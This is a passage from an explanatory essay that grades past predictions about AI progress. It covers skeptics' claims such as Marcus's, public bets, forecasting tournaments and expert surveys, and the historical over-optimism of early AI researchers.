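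Marcus's later accounts of the essay differ in emphasis. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he granted that there had been "obvious and immense progress", but said the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. In *CONFIRMED*, he said the essay's central argument was that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) or abstraction. In another post, he said his target was the slogan "scale is all you need". He has conceded one miss, that the essay did not anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work.

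These readings are consistent with each other and with the text, and the mockery mostly didn't address them. They are also nearly impossible to score, because the essay gave no date, no level of reliability that scaling would fail to reach, and no amount of compute. Developers soon combined scaling with other methods, such as letting models run code and check their own work. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to these additions, and says this supports his view that neural networks need to be combined with older, rule-based techniques. He may be right, but by that reasoning both a stall and rapid progress would have supported him. Only a system that reached general intelligence through scale alone would have refuted him, and no leading company is still trying to build one that way.

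People also disagree about what general intelligence is. Jensen Huang has said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that the term originally referred to flexible competence across a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that recent definitions based on test scores or economic value have weakened it. The claim that some method "will not lead to AGI" can therefore be true under one definition and false under another, given the same evidence.

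Even a precise claim with a deadline can be hard to settle. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* includes a $100 bet that no program would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two of them that year, but it may have won by issuing commands faster than a person can. The bettors had assumed the match would be fair but hadn't defined what that meant, and the list records the outcome as "Unclear".

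### Claims that have held or are still open

Skeptics have won some of these arguments. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't be, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not respond, and at the end of 2025 people were still better than AI at many things.

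The most detailed open bet is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks in December 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

- following a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- understanding a new novel beyond its literal text
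- writing obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts
- mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert
- writing Pulitzer-caliber books
- writing Oscar-caliber screenplays
- making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
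- translating written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. In an ordinary bet at these stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning to expect to break even. The threshold is less clear here because each has promised to donate his amount whatever happens, and only the choice of charity depends on the result.

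Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Three of them require a book, a screenplay or a discovery at the level of the world's top prizes, with little or no human involvement, so he needs AI to manage at least one of those even if it does everything else. When the bet was new, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. They also thought it 96 percent likely that AI would do more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030, so they were not pessimistic about AI in general.

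In September 2026 Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled. His count looks too strict, at least for the mathematical task, which requires a system to translate 20 papers from different fields without a failure. A model that can help write 17 million lines of checked proof is probably close to passing. Alpöge's proof does not clearly meet the standard for a discovery, because he steered Claude toward the approach that worked. But IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude then made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics.

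The video game task may be harder than it looks. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. With a little over a year left, Marcus is still more likely to win, mainly because of the three prize-level tasks.

Other open bets concern AI's effects on the world. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Ho lose if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. With these stakes, they break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Caplan has also made a new bet, that the world will not end before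 2030. He grants in Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will wipe out humanity.

| Claim | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965: counting out moves will not produce masterly chess | None | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Refuted, if he meant future programs |
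| Hofstadter, 1979: no pure chess program will beat everyone | None | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Refuted |
| Hut, 1997: Go may take a hundred years | About 2097 | AlphaGo won in 2016 | Refuted |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: rules cannot capture a left turn | None | Driverless rides for the public since 2020 | Met by another method |
| LeCun, 2022: text cannot teach a model that objects move with a table | None | GPT-3.5 answered correctly | Refuted |
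| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Rapid progress, partly from added tools | Too vague to score |
| Caplan, 2023: AI will not get As on five of six midterms | January 2029 | GPT-4 got As on two in 2023 | Open, almost certainly lost |
| Marcus, 2024: AI will not outsmart every human | End of 2025 | It did not | Held |
| Marcus, 2024: AI will not do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Judges have not ruled | Open |
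| Litt, 2025: AI will not write top mathematics papers alone | 2030 | He conceded in 2026 | Conceded, partly met by another method |

### Which predictions people remember

Most of the claims in this table are famous because they failed, and people rarely quote skeptics who correctly predicted that little would happen. The table therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Suppose that a fraction f of all skeptical claims fail, and that people remember a failed claim with probability p and a successful one with probability q. The share of failures among the remembered claims is then

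f × p / (f × p + (1 − f) × q)

If 20 percent of skeptical claims fail, and people remember 90 percent of the failures but only 10 percent of the successes, then failures make up 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69 percent, of the claims they remember. Skeptics who were right four times out of five would seem to be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the complete list of skeptical claims needed to calculate the real ones.

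Forecasts without deadlines also distort the record. A machine can refute the claim that AI will never do something, but no event can confirm it, because there is always more time. Every such claim that is settled will therefore count as a failure, however good the skeptics' judgment is. Dreyfus, Hofstadter and LeCun all made claims without deadlines, while Marcus's claim about 2025 could succeed because it had one. Conversely, optimists who say that AI will eventually do something can be proved right but never wrong.

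A collection of forecasts chosen on a different basis shows the opposite pattern. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including Musk's guess about 2025 and a forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

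## How far off were numerical forecasts of AI progress?

People remember failed predictions better than successful ones. Forecasting contests mostly avoid this bias because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, set a deadline for each, and score every forecast. Since 2019, several groups have run contests and surveys on AI. Forecasters usually underestimated how well AI models would do on benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin, but they did not underestimate everything, and some groups learned faster than others.

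### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would have reached on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The third tests how well models classify short videos, and the fourth tests how well they recognize images slightly altered to fool them.

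The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, up from 6.9 percent when they made the forecast. The actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the actual score was 67.5 percent. They had assigned probabilities to the whole range of possible scores, and both results were at the far edge of what they had thought possible. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may explain the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but robustness improved somewhat more slowly.

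The size of the error depended heavily on the exact deadline, June 30. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent, that same day. A day earlier, the record was still about 7 percent, and the forecast would have been six points too high instead of 38 points too low. With either deadline, Minerva came about three years earlier than forecast, because the forecast for 2025 was only just above 50 percent.

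Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score.

The 2023 round went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. The MATH record on that date was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had put 41 percent of his probability on lower scores. The MMLU record, set by GPT-4, was at his 66th percentile. Both results were near the middle of what he expected. The combined forecast on the site Metaculus did about as well, or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. Their median in mid-2022 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that a developer could have reached 74.2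 percent just by combining two existing methods.

### Experts and superforecasters

Later in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, then tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions, and the organizers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

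Superforecasters had given models a 9.3 percent chance of reaching the score they did on MATH, 7.2 percent on MMLU and 20.1 percent on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, respectively. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

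All four outcomes depended on better language models, so anyone who underestimated those models would probably miss every one. That makes the result closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

In November 2021, two well-known writers on AI risk gave different odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, put the chance below 8 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely, put it above 16 percent. They staked no money, but Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if it happened, because his probability was at least twice as high (log₂(16/8) = 1). Yudkowsky won, but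 one bit is weak evidence for his wider view, and his 16 percent was not a confident prediction.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost exactly as accurate as each other. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasting by extrapolation, but many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on those. On the AI benchmarks, the forecasters were more accurate than they would have been if they had assumed no change.

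The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They removed 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high.

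The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to optimism about their own field, as well as knowledge of it.

### Test scores and everything else

Forecasters have not made the same mistakes about other kinds of evidence about AI as they have about benchmarks. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions on benchmarks, computing power, research papers and the economy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

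Prieto tested for bias by calculating

u = F(x)

for each question, where x is the actual result and F(x) is the probability that forecasters had put on anything lower. If they have no bias, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they tend to expect too little, the values bunch toward 1. For all the questions together, Prieto found an even spread. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers, and these errors canceled out. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though chance could explain that.

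The finding about computing power is weak evidence about the compute used for AI, because some of the questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were also not very good overall, averaging 0.70 on a scale where a forecaster who knows nothing gets 0. Comparable questions on Metaculus averaged 2.17. Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis that found weak signs that Metaculus forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did, so forecasters on that site did not always underestimate AI.

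Forecasts for 2025 showed nearly the reverse pattern, predicting benchmarks well but revenue poorly. AI Digest asked its newsletter readers and social media followers to predict how AI would change during the year, and 421 responded. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for no more than five years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Epoch AI found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks. It was seven points too high on a software repair benchmark, 13 points too low on a computer use benchmark, and 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. Respondents who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate than the rest, so enthusiasm about AI does not by itself explain the forecasts' accuracy.

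They did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high. About half of that error came from an outdated starting point. AI Digest had told them that revenue was $4.7 billion, based partly on figures from August 2024, but it was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold rather than the 3.4-fold their forecast implied.

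Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely fast progress, the largest AI company's annual revenue rate was only $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

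Public concern grew more slowly than AI Digest's respondents expected. They predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from surveys of published AI researchers. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the organizers call high-level machine intelligence. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with nearly identical questions. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), both rounds went to recent authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Later rounds covered six conferences and journals.

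| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | about 700 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

*2022 AI expert survey results* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the first two dates. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey round, gives the later two. AI Impacts did not publish that round until September 2026. The forecast date hardly moved in the six years to 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months.

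Nobody can calculate the error in these dates until the event happens, but the direction of the changes is still informative. If researchers were already using all the evidence they had, new evidence should push their estimate later about as often as earlier. Three changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four, so this is only a hint that the dates have been too late, especially since different people answered each time.

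The wording of the question affected forecasts more than eight years of news did. In the 2024 survey, some researchers instead estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. Their even-chance date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates ought to be close, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the date for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

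The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance by 2035. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. This is probably why Sarma and colleagues put the change between 2022 and 2023 at 13 years instead of 12.

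Forecasts of specific achievements are easier to score. The 2016 survey included 32 of them, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded in 2023 that the researchers got the overall pace "just right", even though ChatGPT had surprised much of the public. Researchers did far worse on one achievement in the December 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's models did this in September 2026, after 21 months instead of about 30 years. This is only one question, and people cite it because the miss was so large.

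The sample may have made the forecasts less accurate. AI Impacts got replies from only about 10 percent of the researchers it contacted. The organizers also think the survey underrepresented people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

### Forecasts for 2026

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has collected monthly predictions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

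In an early forecasting round, 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, a panelist who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030. The best actual score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Not all of that jump was due to better models. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems in the full set because they contained errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58 percent on the old version. The 2025 forecasts and the September 2026 score may therefore refer to different versions of the test. But the score at the end of 2025, before the corrections, was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year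 later.

The same thing happened in programming. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. However, the test had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14 percent would have meant solving about two, so a difference of three problems made the forecast look five years too slow.

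The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a survey in which panelists predicted METR's 80 percent time horizon for the end of 2026. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, and the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, according to the report.

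The experts' figure implies 1.2 doublings in about eight and a half months, or one every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. At the rate METR had published in January, one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The experts expected a sharp slowdown after that. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and going from 3.4 to eight hours in three to four years would mean one doubling about every two and a half years.

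Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, also underestimated AI progress. On January 14 she predicted a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too low, and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

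In November, METR reported a working week for the best models. If that means roughly 40 hours, the result is at the top of Cotra's first range but well below her second guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but it suggests that forecasters can overcorrect after underestimating a trend.

In the same January post, Cotra named ten things AI might do in 2026, five that she thought about 80 percent likely and five about 20 percent likely. She should therefore have expected about 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 to happen by the end of the year. When she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It had probably also made a passable choose-your-own-adventure game. She counted a fourth, writing a paper for a leading mathematics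 journal, as achieved "in spirit", because AI had proved suitable theorems but might not explain them well enough. Nobody had reported an AI organizing a wedding. Four out of an expected five by mid-August is somewhat fast, and Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, a much smaller error than those of 2022.

### Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP's experts in August and September 2025 gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts' estimates varied widely, with a quarter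 of them putting the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less.

About a year later, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

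Yet the panel's forecast for 2027 will probably count as correct. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and its rules require at least two years to pass after a solution appears in a suitable publication. A proof published in late 2026 therefore can't qualify before late 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and gave a 2 percent chance for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

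The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows what this does to the record. It is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", Mayland will score 0.0004 and the median expert 0.01, which are both excellent. A panelist who thought that AI was decades away from such mathematics will score just as well as one who had read the rules. If the Clay institute recognizes one of the proofs by 2030, Mayland will score 0.36 on that question and the median expert 0.64. Even that is uncertain, since the institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far.

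Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it first, 20 months after he spoke, so his estimate was off by only about two months.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is an even stricter question, because it requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the forecasters' median date was December 2035. Only 17 people had made a forecast, so the median is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

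### Who has improved

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| August 2021 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
| 2022 | Domain experts | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Price of renewable hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
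| Around January 2025 | AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Around January 2025 | AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Around January 2025 | AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Around January 2025 | AI Digest respondents | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Around January 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
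| Around January 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week by November |
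| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

Errors have shrunk most for people who follow AI closely and predict benchmark scores about a year ahead. Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and AI Digest's respondents all did far better on benchmarks than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2022. Todd says his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, when he stopped assuming that progress would return to its slower pre-2024 pace. Shorter forecasting periods might explain part of the improvement, since the olympiad forecasts were made three years ahead. But Prieto found no sign that accuracy in the Metaculus tournament depended on how far ahead people forecast.

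Forecasts by broader groups of experts show little sign of improvement. LEAP's panelists were too low on programming in late 2025 and almost certainly too low on time horizons in spring 2026, even though they could see how earlier forecasts had turned out. On FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents predicted around the start of 2025 that the score would be 40 percent at the end of that year. Todd had more information when he made his forecast in August, but he predicted only 32 percent for the end of 2026, and most of the panel predicted even less.

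Superforecasters had the worst record on AI in 2022, but they have changed their minds more than the experts have. In spring 2026 their median date for an eight-hour time horizon at 80 percent reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 had risen 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale since the previous summer, about twice the experts' increase of 0.20. They now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner, in 2047 instead of 2050.

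Those last two dates are partly guesses about other panelists' opinions, because the question asked when more than half the panel would agree that such AI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier misreported answers to a similar question, presenting panelists' guesses about what the panel would later say as the probabilities of rapid AI progress. It corrected the report after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

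Accuracy on short-range forecasts does not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views of long-term risks, whether from AI or anything else. A better test will come in 2030, when another group of the tournament's questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

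## When did forecasters expect too much of AI?

Optimists about AI have made failed predictions too, starting in 1957. That year Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem in that time. They made both predictions in a lecture to operations researchers, as Simon (1998) confirmed in an email, and a journal printed the text in 1958. The ten years ended in 1967 or 1968, depending on whether they are counted from the lecture or its publication.

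In 1968 the best chess programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *simon-newell-1958*, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. The predicted theorem came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, though a person had posed the conjecture. Both milestones took roughly 40 years instead of ten. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes an acquaintance of Simon's who laughed "because I knew too much about chess" after reading about the chess program behind the forecast.

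Simon and Newell also said in the lecture that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). They gave no date, but in 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines could not do this by 1985, and they still can't.

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what he believed, though it is reasonable evidence of what the public was hearing about AI in 1970.

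In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time. In 1989 he lost to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, so he would have lost the bet if it had run for 25 years instead of ten.

### Always twenty years away

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 to find out whether they follow a pattern. Two researchers had searched the literature for them. Of the predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given with a 50 percent probability, or the median answer of a survey.

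Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after their forecast. Of the 62 predictions labeled as coming from experts, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 others. One explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong during their career. Similarly, Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's law is always ten years away. But the pattern is not very strong, since almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range. Another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, had less support. Only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

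Armstrong and Sotala also reported, because of a spreadsheet mistake, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. People have often cited this finding to dismiss experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Five people, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article about Minsky, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

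Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual field. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, who had the most reason to hope that it was near, 54 percent had predicted it within 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of people outside these fields and futurism. The predictions still clustered in that range for every group except the outsiders, though the groups were small.

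The data also included duplicates and entries collected in a biased way. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version without them, which has 65 predictions instead of 95. In this version, all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole set. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)^6, or 1.6 percent. So the early optimism was probably real, at least among people who published their predictions.

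People who publicly predicted that AI would arrive soon were not typical. AI Impacts found that survey respondents give dates about a decade later than similar people do in public statements, presumably because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to announce it. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed dozens of his colleagues, and most of them thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The original database counted his entire survey as one prediction, giving it the same weight as a single remark in a magazine. Selective memory therefore distorts the record of optimists as well as that of skeptics.

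Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found the two groups similar. This result is hard to interpret because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. That favors short-range predictions, so the failed ones should have looked more optimistic than the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the similarity therefore suggests, if anything, that older predictions differed from newer ones.

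Armstrong and Sotala's most useful point, which doesn't depend on the data, is that people can predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it needs a new insight. Moore's law is their best example of steady work. Forecasts like Moravec's, which use the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive, assume that AI also needs only steady work, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often don't show this. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012 they guessed that one was probably not about to appear, and in 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

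### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* asked Spanish radiologists how the forecast had turned out. José Luis del Cura, a former president of their professional society, said the number of radiologists had risen and demand for them had risen even more.

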